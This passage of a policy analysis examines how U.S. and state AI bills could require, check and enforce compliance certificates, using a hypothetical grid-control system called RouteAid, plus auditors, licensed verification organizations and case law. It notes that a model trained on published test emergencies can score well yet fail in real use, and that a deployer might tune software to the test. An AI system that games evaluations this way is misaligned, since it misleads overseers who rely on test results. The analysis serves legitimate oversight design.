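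Section 906 adds a separate signed statement with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to twenty. Prosecutors first tried these charges against Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and some testified against him.

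The evidence that personal signatures change conduct is thin. The cleanest test came in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, before most of the new Act had taken effect. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that the stock market hardly reacted. Hirtle, in a 2006 study of 42 bank holding companies, found small gains in share prices when executives certified the accounts, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge. Both studies measure what investors learned from the signatures, not whether executives behaved better.

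Studies of conduct have the opposite weakness, because they can't separate the effect of the signature from that of everything else that changed in 2002, including new rules for auditors. Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously afterward. Cohen, Dey and Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), found that after the Act managers boosted reported profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or advertising to reach a target. Similarly, if certifying a false test result became too risky, an AI deployer might tune its software to the 1,000 published emergencies and certify a true but uninformative score.

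There is also no good evidence that signing a certificate at the top makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported this effect for people who signed a form before filling it in, but several of the same researchers failed to reproduce it in 2020. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance each year for the state's attorney general. The officer would have had to describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the statement and any outside parties relied on. This is a useful variation because an officer can't easily write that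 description without doing some of the checking. An earlier version of the bill put the statement under penalty of perjury, but the bill's author removed that provision in August 2024.

On this evidence, a personal signature is easy to require and probably helps a little, mainly because an officer who has to sign will ask subordinates for proof. The signatory should be someone who can see the test results and has the authority to switch the system off. At Redwater, that is more likely to be the chief operating officer than the chief executive.

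### California's ban on false statements

SB 53, which California enacted a year after the veto, does not require a certificate. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, and it bars every frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Honesty alone therefore doesn't excuse a careless claim, which makes the standard close to negligence in practice.

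The ban on false statements covers far more than a certificate would, including blog posts, investor presentations and a chief executive's answers in an interview. Its weakness is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to say less. SB 53 limits this by making developers publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. But no developer has to state on a particular day that it has complied with its framework. An investigator may have to piece that claim together from several documents before trying to show it was false, whereas a certificate states it in one sentence. The two work well together, so a drafter who requires a certificate should still ban false statements outside it.

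### A certificate for a grid-control system

Suppose that Redwater discovers its mistake, repairs RouteAid and tests the new version, 4.3. It could then send the Secretary this certificate:

1. This certificate covers RouteAid version 4.3, with the digital fingerprint and settings in the annex, as Redwater uses it to open and close switches on overloaded lines.
2. From 10 to 14 July 2028 Redwater tested this version by the method in TEVV Standard E-1. It succeeded in 996 of 1,000 emergencies. The standard requires 995.
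3. In 50 trials, control-room staff regained manual control within 10 seconds every time, as the standard requires.
4. RouteAid contains Calder AI's model C-3, which Redwater has trained further on its own grid data. Calder has told Redwater in writing that it did not train C-3 on the standard's test emergencies. Redwater asked for the supporting records listed in the annex and found nothing that contradicts this.
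5. Redwater uses C-3 within the limits in Calder's documentation of 2 June 2028.
6. Redwater made the inquiries listed in the annex and knows of no change, test result or incident that makes this certificate false or misleading.
7. Redwater therefore certifies that RouteAid version 4.3 complies with Standard E-1.

The chief operating officer signs for Redwater, dates the certificate 1 August 2028 and adds that he or she has read the test report and the results of the inquiries.

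A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the software's files, which changes if anyone alters them. Had Redwater compared fingerprints the first time, it would have caught the swap even if Calder had kept the old version number, provided that the model ran on Redwater's own machines. The rest of the file behind the certificate would look like this:

| Statement | Evidence in Redwater's file | What must come from Calder |
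|---|---|---|
| 1. System and use | Fingerprint, settings, list of switches the software controls | Exact version of C-3 |
| 2. Test result | Full log of all 1,000 runs, simulator version, names of the testers | Nothing, if Redwater runs the model itself |
| 3. Manual control | Timed records of the 50 trials | Nothing |
| 4. Training data | Calder's letter, Redwater's questions and the replies, records of Redwater's own training | Nearly everything about C-3 |
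| 5. Permitted use | Calder's documentation, with Redwater's comparison | List of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses |
| 6. No contrary information | Incident log, internal sign-offs, release notes | Notice of later changes and newly found flaws |

Statement 4 matters because a model that has seen the test during training can score well on it but perform badly in a real emergency. Redwater could not rely on section 206(c) of the U.S. Senate's 2024 text, which section 207(e) applies to certification, to find out whether this had happened. The "overview" of training data that Calder must provide could easily omit 1,000 simulator files, and Calder's general duty to provide what the deployer reasonably needs applies only to the risk assessment. The committee carried that duty over to certification without extending it to what a TEVV standard requires.

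Statement 6 has a timing problem because Calder's duty to disclose risks covers only those known or reasonably foreseeable "at the time of the development" of the model. If Calder's engineers found a dangerous flaw six months after the sale, the section wouldn't clearly require them to tell Redwater. A better clause would require the developer to answer in writing any question that a standard includes for developers, and to report later changes and flaws within a few days.

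Under section 207(e), the developer's duty begins when the developer enters into a "contractual or licensing agreement" with the deployer. If Redwater had instead downloaded a free model, the model's license might count as such an agreement. In that case, the developer would have to provide documents to a company it did not know about, and the practical solution would be to publish them with the model.

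Car law already divides responsibility between companies in this position. An ambulance builder often starts with a chassis and cab from a truck maker. For each safety standard, Section 30115(b), in FindLaw's copy, lets the builder certify that it has followed the specifications in the truck maker's compliance documents. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the builder can instead take responsibility itself for meeting that standard. Congress could offer AI deployers the same choice. Redwater could stay within Calder's documented limits and rely on Calder's statements, or exceed those limits and take responsibility for the result. Because Redwater retrained C-3, it would have to take responsibility for whatever the retraining affected, so statement 2 relies on Redwater's own tests of the finished system.

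### When the certificate lapses

Section 207(e) sets no expiry date for the certificate. A critical-impact AI organization must update its risk assessment at least every two years, but nothing requires it to renew the certificate at the same time. Oddly, the 2024 text is stricter about the lower, high-impact tier, where a company must update its transparency report after a material change to the system's purpose or the type of data it processes or learns from. One could argue that a retrained system is new and so needs a new certificate, but the bill doesn't define when a changed system counts as a new one.

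The safest rule is that a certificate covers one version, in one use, under one edition of the standard. If Redwater replaces or retrains C-3, the certificate should lapse as soon as the new version goes into service, because even a little training can change how a model behaves in cases nobody has checked. It should also lapse if Redwater gives the same software a new job, such as choosing which neighborhoods lose power in a shortage. Letting RouteAid operate switches without a person watching is also a new use, even if none of its files change.

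A strict rule could make companies slow to install security fixes, which would be dangerous in a power grid. For an urgent fix that doesn't change the model or its settings, Redwater could keep its certificate for 14 days while it repeats the test. A change to the colors on the operator's screen needs only a one-line note in the file. Even if Redwater changes nothing, the certificate should expire after a year, since new power plants and lines will have changed the grid.

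Systems that learn continuously would never hold a certificate for long under this rule. The EU AI Act lets the provider of such a system describe planned changes in its original assessment, and changes within that plan don't require a new one. A drafter could copy this for certificates if the company also states how far performance may drift and tests for it regularly.

Redwater cannot apply any of these rules if Calder hosts the model and changes it without notice. Its contract should fix the model version or guarantee enough notice to test the new one. Large customers can probably negotiate this, but a small water company may need the law to require it.

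### Compelled speech

A company that doesn't want to certify can argue that the government is forcing it to speak, since the First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review. By default, a law that dictates what someone must say gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

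Businesses have had the most success challenging laws that require them to give opinions about harm. California ordered online businesses to report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked the requirement in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). According to passages in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court classed the reports as "subjective opinions" rather than commercial speech and so applied strict scrutiny. Business2Community reported that the court also rejected the state's argument that the reports were not compelled speech because they were confidential. A drafter therefore can't solve the compelled-speech problem by having companies file their certificates privately.

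The government replies that companies routinely file facts with regulators, on matters such as wages, pollution and drug side effects. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) supports this. Oregon made drug companies report to a state agency when they raised the price of certain drugs by 10 percent or more in a year, and the agency published most of what it received. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law, including a requirement to explain what had contributed to the increase. One of the three judges would have struck down that requirement, but he accepted the duty to report plain facts such as prices and sales revenue.

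The same court drew the line more sharply on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws on climate disclosure. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These are facts about the company that investors can use, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets". But the court held that California probably can't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of their own financial risk from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk assessments required companies to predict uncertain events and make value-laden judgments on a contested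 political subject. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, so it could change.

Most of Redwater's certificate is safe under that distinction. Statements 2 and 3 report the results of Redwater's tests of its own system. Statement 4, as drafted, covers only what Calder told Redwater and what Redwater did to check it. It would be riskier if Redwater had to vouch for Calder's training data, because the court objected to making companies report on conduct and data outside their control.

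It would be much harder to defend the parts of SB 1047's annual statement that asked a developer to assess how much harm its model might cause. SB 53's required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments face the same objection. California could answer that the summaries describe tests and policies the developer already has, for a product it is selling. That argument is reasonable, but *Sanchez* has weakened it.

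The closest ruling on AI concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces his reasoning that the law probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between models. He also complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for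 facts rather than judgments, and to tie them to a product or service.

That last piece of advice is hard to apply to S. 3312, because Redwater doesn't sell RouteAid to anyone, so a certificate about it doesn't help a customer choose a product. The government could say that Redwater sells electricity transmission, and that the software affects how reliable the service is. It could also argue that it is regulating conduct. Congress can forbid a company to run a power grid with software that fails a test, and can require a record showing that the software passed. California tried a similar argument in *NetChoice* and lost, but the conduct it wanted to regulate was largely the display of speech, and switching power lines isn't speech.

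The risk assessment in section 206 is more vulnerable than the certificate because it must cover a system's expected costs and benefits and the company's approach to risk. In 2024 the committee added a severability clause, section 211, so the rest of the title would survive if a court struck down one provision. The clause could matter a good deal, because in *Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit allowed some emissions reports and blocked others. It then sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the allowed reports could stand without the blocked ones.

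## Choosing who checks the certificate

Redwater signed its own certificate, and S. 3312 doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine RouteAid. The Senate committee seems to have noticed this in 2024, when it dropped "Self-" from the heading on certification and told the Secretary of Commerce to plan how to determine whether companies complied. Neither edit changed who signs. Judges give a heading little weight when the text below it is clear, and Section 207 doesn't set up auditors or a laboratory.

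The edits gave a Secretary who wanted outside checks more room to require them. A testing standard could have required an independent laboratory to run the 1,000 simulated emergencies, and a company that objected could no longer cite a heading on self-certification. The company could still argue that Congress would have mentioned outside laboratories if it had wanted them. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question without deferring to the department, so a drafter who wants the certificate checked should specify who checks it.

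A law can use any of four arrangements, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What the checker can see | Independence | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification with later spot checks | Only what it can buy or has a legal right to demand | High for the checker, none for the signer | Low | No delay | Nobody looks at most certificates |
| Auditor hired by the company | Most records, on the company's premises and terms | Low, because the client can hire someone else next year | Moderate | Weeks or months, often after release | A lenient report |
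| Licensed IVO | Most records, continuously | Higher, if losing the license would hurt more than losing the client | High | Regular reports, with urgent ones in days | Too few IVOs for the government to punish one |
| Government testing or approval | Whatever the statute provides | High toward the company, less certain toward politicians | High | Slow if approval must come first | A backlog, or reliance on the company's own work |

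### Self-certification with spot checks

Self-certification works for cars because NHTSA tests some of them afterward. The agency publishes a test procedure for each safety standard and chooses models to test partly by their sales and past failures. Private laboratories under contract do most of the testing. When a car fails, NHTSA asks the maker for the evidence behind its certificate, and the maker usually ends up recalling the model. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, and the agency can test only a tiny share of them. But cars of the same model are nearly identical, so one failed test can expose a defect in 100,000 vehicles.

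A public chatbot is in one respect even easier to sample. An official can open an ordinary account, and testing one version gives evidence about the product that millions of customers use. But developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes for months before release, and nobody can buy those. Redwater doesn't sell RouteAid either. Spot checks on such systems can work only if the law lets the department demand the certified version, with its fingerprint and settings, and run it on the department's own simulator. If Calder hosts the underlying model, the department needs the same right against Calder.

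The Pentagon's experience shows what can happen without outside checks. By the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified defense information had to meet 110 NIST security requirements, and they assessed themselves. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently take basic precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in. That year the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sorts contractors by the sensitivity of the information they hold.

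At Level 1, a contractor still assesses itself once a year against 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, a contractor must meet all 110 requirements, and most need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check. In its rule for the program, the department expected about 139,000 companies at Level 1, 77,000 that would need a private assessor and 1,500 that would need a government one. It estimated that a private assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000. Assessors cannot assess a company that they advised on its preparations in the previous three years.

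An AI law could copy CMMC's tiers. A regulator with few inspectors can accept self-certification from most deployers and send its own staff to the handful whose failure would be disastrous. The three-year interval between assessments doesn't suit software that can change every month. CMMC was also slow to take effect, although its requirements already existed when the Pentagon announced it. Under the Pentagon's schedule, contracts began to require private assessments routinely only on 10 November 2026, seven years after the announcement. Congress would start further behind with AI, because somebody must first write the standards.

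### Auditors whom the company hires

The July FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published framework. The bill includes some sensible protections. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor gets timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it read documents on the premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes.

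The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about what the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary for AI Security only the redacted report, even on request, while the general clause on redactions requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes. The second rule is better, because a developer could otherwise redact the most important finding and keep it from the government.

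The larger weakness is that the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. The bill doesn't require rotation or clearly stop an auditor from selling advice to the developer it audits. Public companies and their accountants have had to follow rules on both since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Illinois will be the first state to try such audits, starting in 2028. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, treats them as the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. The July FRONTIER text might have displaced these audits before they started, but the November revision would not affect them. Developers will have to publish frameworks in Illinois for a year before anyone audits them, which will give auditors some documents to practice on.

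The White House has moved faster, but only by agreement. On 3 December 2026 its SI Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, met six companies that had signed an AI accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company promised to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to "monitor model safety". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) identifies the original document as a statement the White House posted on its Rapid Response 47 account on X on the evening of the meeting.

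The promise is voluntary, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. "Monitor" may also mean something looser than an audit. A company could keep this promise by hiring a consultant who watches its tests and reports privately to its managers.

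In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter asking the two Senate leaders to require independent audits. One of them, John Thune, had introduced S. 3312.

The best evidence on what independence requires comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to those plants by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned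 more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making numbers up rather than measuring badly. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

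The July bill's ban on result-dependent fees would have done little in Gujarat. Plants didn't need to write such a term into the contract, because auditors knew that a plant could take its business elsewhere. That incentive doesn't depend on what the auditor measures, and there is no reason to expect it to be weaker when the client is worth a trillion dollars. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but its results are a strong reason to take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

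Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. A second engineer can check a reading by holding a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later. For AI, a second laboratory could rerun Redwater's 1,000 emergencies in much the same way, but it couldn't easily repeat an auditor's opinion that a developer had "substantially complied" with a vague framework. A lottery also needs a reasonable number of auditors, and Gujarat had dozens. If only four or five firms were qualified, the Under Secretary could instead choose one for each developer, after hearing any objection about conflicts or trade secrets, and keep it in place for a fixed term. Funding the audits is easier, since the bill already has large developers pay fees to cover the cost of the register. Congress could extend those fees to cover audits and have the Under Secretary pay the auditors.

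### Licensed verification organizations

The July FRONTIER bill gives the largest developers an additional checker, the IVO. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), all large developers would have hired an IVO for both audits and assessments under the June draft. By July the sponsors had given the yearly audit to unlicensed firms and kept IVOs only for very large developers, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A very large developer needs both the audit and the IVO's assessment, and nothing in the two sections prevents one firm from doing both.

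To get a license, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and its proposed subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find every element of this plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. Section 5, which sets out the IVOs' duties, doesn't specify who pays IVOs or on what terms. The ban on fees that depend on the result appears only in the section on audits, so the rules would have to repeat it for it to cover IVOs.

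An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, which leaves the developer less chance to negotiate over a draft. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendation. The IVO has seven days to say whether that response is adequate, and the Under Secretary gets the exchange within 30 days of the original report. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier finding, it must report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

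Suppose an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate but doesn't think a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires the developer to describe what it intends to do, and sets fines for not filing that description or for lying in it. Section 5 doesn't clearly require the developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations, and the Secretary can suspend a model only when the risk is imminent. The Under Secretary's rules are supposed to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. Because a good deal would depend on those rules, Congress should probably put the duty to take corrective action in the statute.

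The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it loses its independence, if it departs seriously from its plan, if its methods become obsolete or if it fails in its duties under section 5. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if a model the IVO verified turns out to have lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out.

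This gives IVOs a powerful reason to be careful, which a developer can't remove by paying more. It also encourages them to recommend too much. An IVO that lists 80 possible improvements in each report has a defense for almost any failure, but the developer has to guess which few matter. Congress could discourage this by making revocation depend on whether the IVO followed its approved methods competently. By contrast, the bill protects IVOs almost completely from lawsuits.

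A regulator may also hesitate to use such a harsh penalty when few firms are left. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million without convicting the firm, partly because Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier and another failure would have left three large firms to audit most of corporate America. If there were three IVOs, the Under Secretary would face the same difficulty at the first scandal. Fines and a ban on taking new clients would be easier to use, so a drafter should add them.

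Accounting also offers some evidence that inspecting the checkers improves their work. Since 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has registered and inspected the firms that audit American-listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them with foreign auditors whose governments didn't. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The auditors were not assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between countries might explain some of this. Inspection also doesn't make auditors reliable. In its 2023 inspections the board found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. It deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is presumably lower.

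The argument for IVOs is mostly about flexibility. King, who writes for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors new technology, praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* for licensing assessors instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. An IVO can change its tests faster than Congress can amend a statute, but so could a government agency with the power to revise its own test methods. The clearer advantages of using private bodies are that they can pay market salaries and that a failure by one of several doesn't disable the whole system.

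The sponsors knew the system might go wrong, so they would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they remain. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this as a sign that lawmakers remember what happened in finance.

### Government testing and approval

Of the three main bills, the SAFE AI draft relies most on federal staff. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Most of this would start 18 months after enactment. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release but leave the testing to private IVOs. The revised FRONTIER Act would also leave testing to IVOs. MONITOR's sponsor, Schiff, seems to have wanted checkers inside the companies as well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving,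 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called placing "truly independent monitors" there one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

An evaluator who works inside the company can see a model months before the public does, ask the people who trained it what worried them, and notice when a test is skipped. No other arrangement offers as much. The risk is that the evaluator may come to sympathize with the company's difficulties and may want to work there later for several times the salary. Bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks and know this problem well. Short postings and a ban on joining the company for a year or two afterward would help, but would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

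In 2024, while chairing the committee that amended S. 3312, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a less strict approach in her Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have had NIST's AI Safety Institute write voluntary standards and set up testbeds where government laboratories and companies could try out AI systems together. This would have built the expertise that a compulsory regime needs, but no company would have had to submit a model, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed away.

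The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that government control of entry to the AI market protects the companies already there, since they can handle the paperwork and the wait most easily. This objection is somewhat persuasive against a licensing bill that covers everyone, less so against one that applies only to developers with billions in revenue, and hardly at all against voluntary testbeds. Delay is a better objection to MONITOR. If approval takes four months and a developer releases a new model every six, the public will usually be using the older model, with its older safeguards.

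Approval doesn't guarantee that the government has checked what it approves, either. The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The FAA kept more of the work on the MAX at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent the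 FAA certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers said they didn't know about it. In a company survey that a House committee later obtained, 39 percent of the Boeing employees doing this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

Delegation made some sense, since Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA and the system had a good safety record for decades. The problem was that Boeing employed the checkers and controlled what information reached the agency. In 2020 Congress responded by giving the FAA a say over each delegate and setting penalties for managers who interfere with them.

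IVOs would at least work for someone other than the developer, and section 5 gives them a direct channel to the government. But a Commerce official who approves a model based on an IVO's report could be as badly informed as the FAA was about MCAS if the developer changed the model after the IVO tested it. The July bill's seven-day report partly addresses this, but the IVO has to find out about the change first. It would be better to require the developer to tell the IVO before changing a model's safeguards or training. Aviation is also an easier case than frontier AI, because engineers know what an aircraft must not do and the FAA had decades of accident investigations behind its rules.

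Government checkers need protection from politicians as well. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent. A president close to one developer, or angry with another, could use that channel to influence a test. Nobody has shown this has happened. A statute could make such influence harder by giving the head of testing a fixed term and requiring the center to publish its results, with secrets removed, before the Secretary decides anything.

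### Whether enough auditors exist

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for this work. AVERI doesn't sell audits. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), defines an audit as using secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

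Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited check of particular systems, roughly the best that outside evaluators do now. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Under the July FRONTIER bill, IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments with access to staff and internal systems, which would go some way beyond current practice.

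The small number of clients makes it easier to find enough staff. Suppose five very large developers each need a team of 15 people all year, and 15 large developers each need eight people for three months. That makes 75 full-time jobs for the IVOs and 30 for the auditors, or 105 in all. These team sizes are guesses, but even three times as many people wouldn't be impossible to find. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

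Finding people who are both expert and independent is much harder. Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small nonprofits or young companies that depend on developers for access to models. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier laboratory have worked at one and may still own shares in it. Large accounting firms have many auditors who can check whether a company followed a procedure, but few who can tell whether a test for biological weapons was sound. A strict reading of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" might disqualify the specialists and leave only the accountants.

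Teams that combine the two would be a reasonable start. The July bill allows them, since an IVO can subcontract part of an assessment if it stays responsible for all of it. The law could also let specialists sell their shares in a former employer and wait a year before assessing it, instead of excluding them from the field. In 2024 John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, who both sponsored S. 3312, proposed that NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI. These would be useful now, because six companies have less than four weeks to choose an auditor and no agreed description of a good one.

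The shortage also affects when the duties start. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the President signed the July text on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first license then took six months, developers would have until about the end of 2028 to hire an IVO. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. S. 3312 had the same defect because of its missing standards. Congress could require government staff to do the assessments if no IVO has a license after 18 months.

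### Private bodies with public power

Any law that relies on IVOs will also meet the constitutional objection that Congress may not hand its power to regulate to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry, including producers who disagreed. The Court was particularly troubled that companies would regulate their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers only proposed prices and a government commission decided on them.

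The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on 27 June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit manages the fund and estimates its needs each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate companies pay. A conservative consumer group argued that Congress had given the FCC too much freedom to raise money, and that the FCC had passed its power to the nonprofit.

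The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a private body may advise and assist an agency as long as the agency keeps the power to decide. The nonprofit makes projections under the FCC's rules, but the FCC sets the rate and can reject the projections. The challengers had complained that the FCC almost never rejected them, but this did not persuade the majority.

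On that reasoning, the IVOs in the July bill are probably safe. The Under Secretary approves their methods before they start and can order a second assessment to test their findings. Their reports don't force a developer to stop anything, since only the Secretary can suspend a model. The rule that IVOs must be independent of the AI industry also avoids the problem in *Carter Coal*, because no developer would be judging a rival.

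A law that required an IVO's approval for release would be more open to constitutional challenge, since a private firm could then keep a product off the market on its own authority. Courts have disagreed about how much power Congress can give private bodies. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had violated the Constitution by letting a private horse-racing authority investigate and punish violations, although other appeals courts had upheld the same law. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute.

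A bill like MONITOR should have a Commerce official issue or refuse each approval, with the power to overrule the IVO either way and a duty to give reasons. That official would need enough technical staff to understand what he or she was signing, unlike the FAA's engineers, who did not understand MCAS.

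## Finding false or outdated certificates, and the penalties

Redwater's first certificate for RouteAid was false because nobody had tested version 4.2, the version in use. Real overloads on a well-run line are rare, so Redwater might have used the software for a year without a visible problem. The Commerce Department would have had a signed certificate on file and no particular reason to doubt it.

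### How anyone would find out

The frontier laws rely heavily on incident reports. Under the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Legislature, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report.

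The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The July FRONTIER bill drops that condition for both, so a developer would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had yet used them to do harm.

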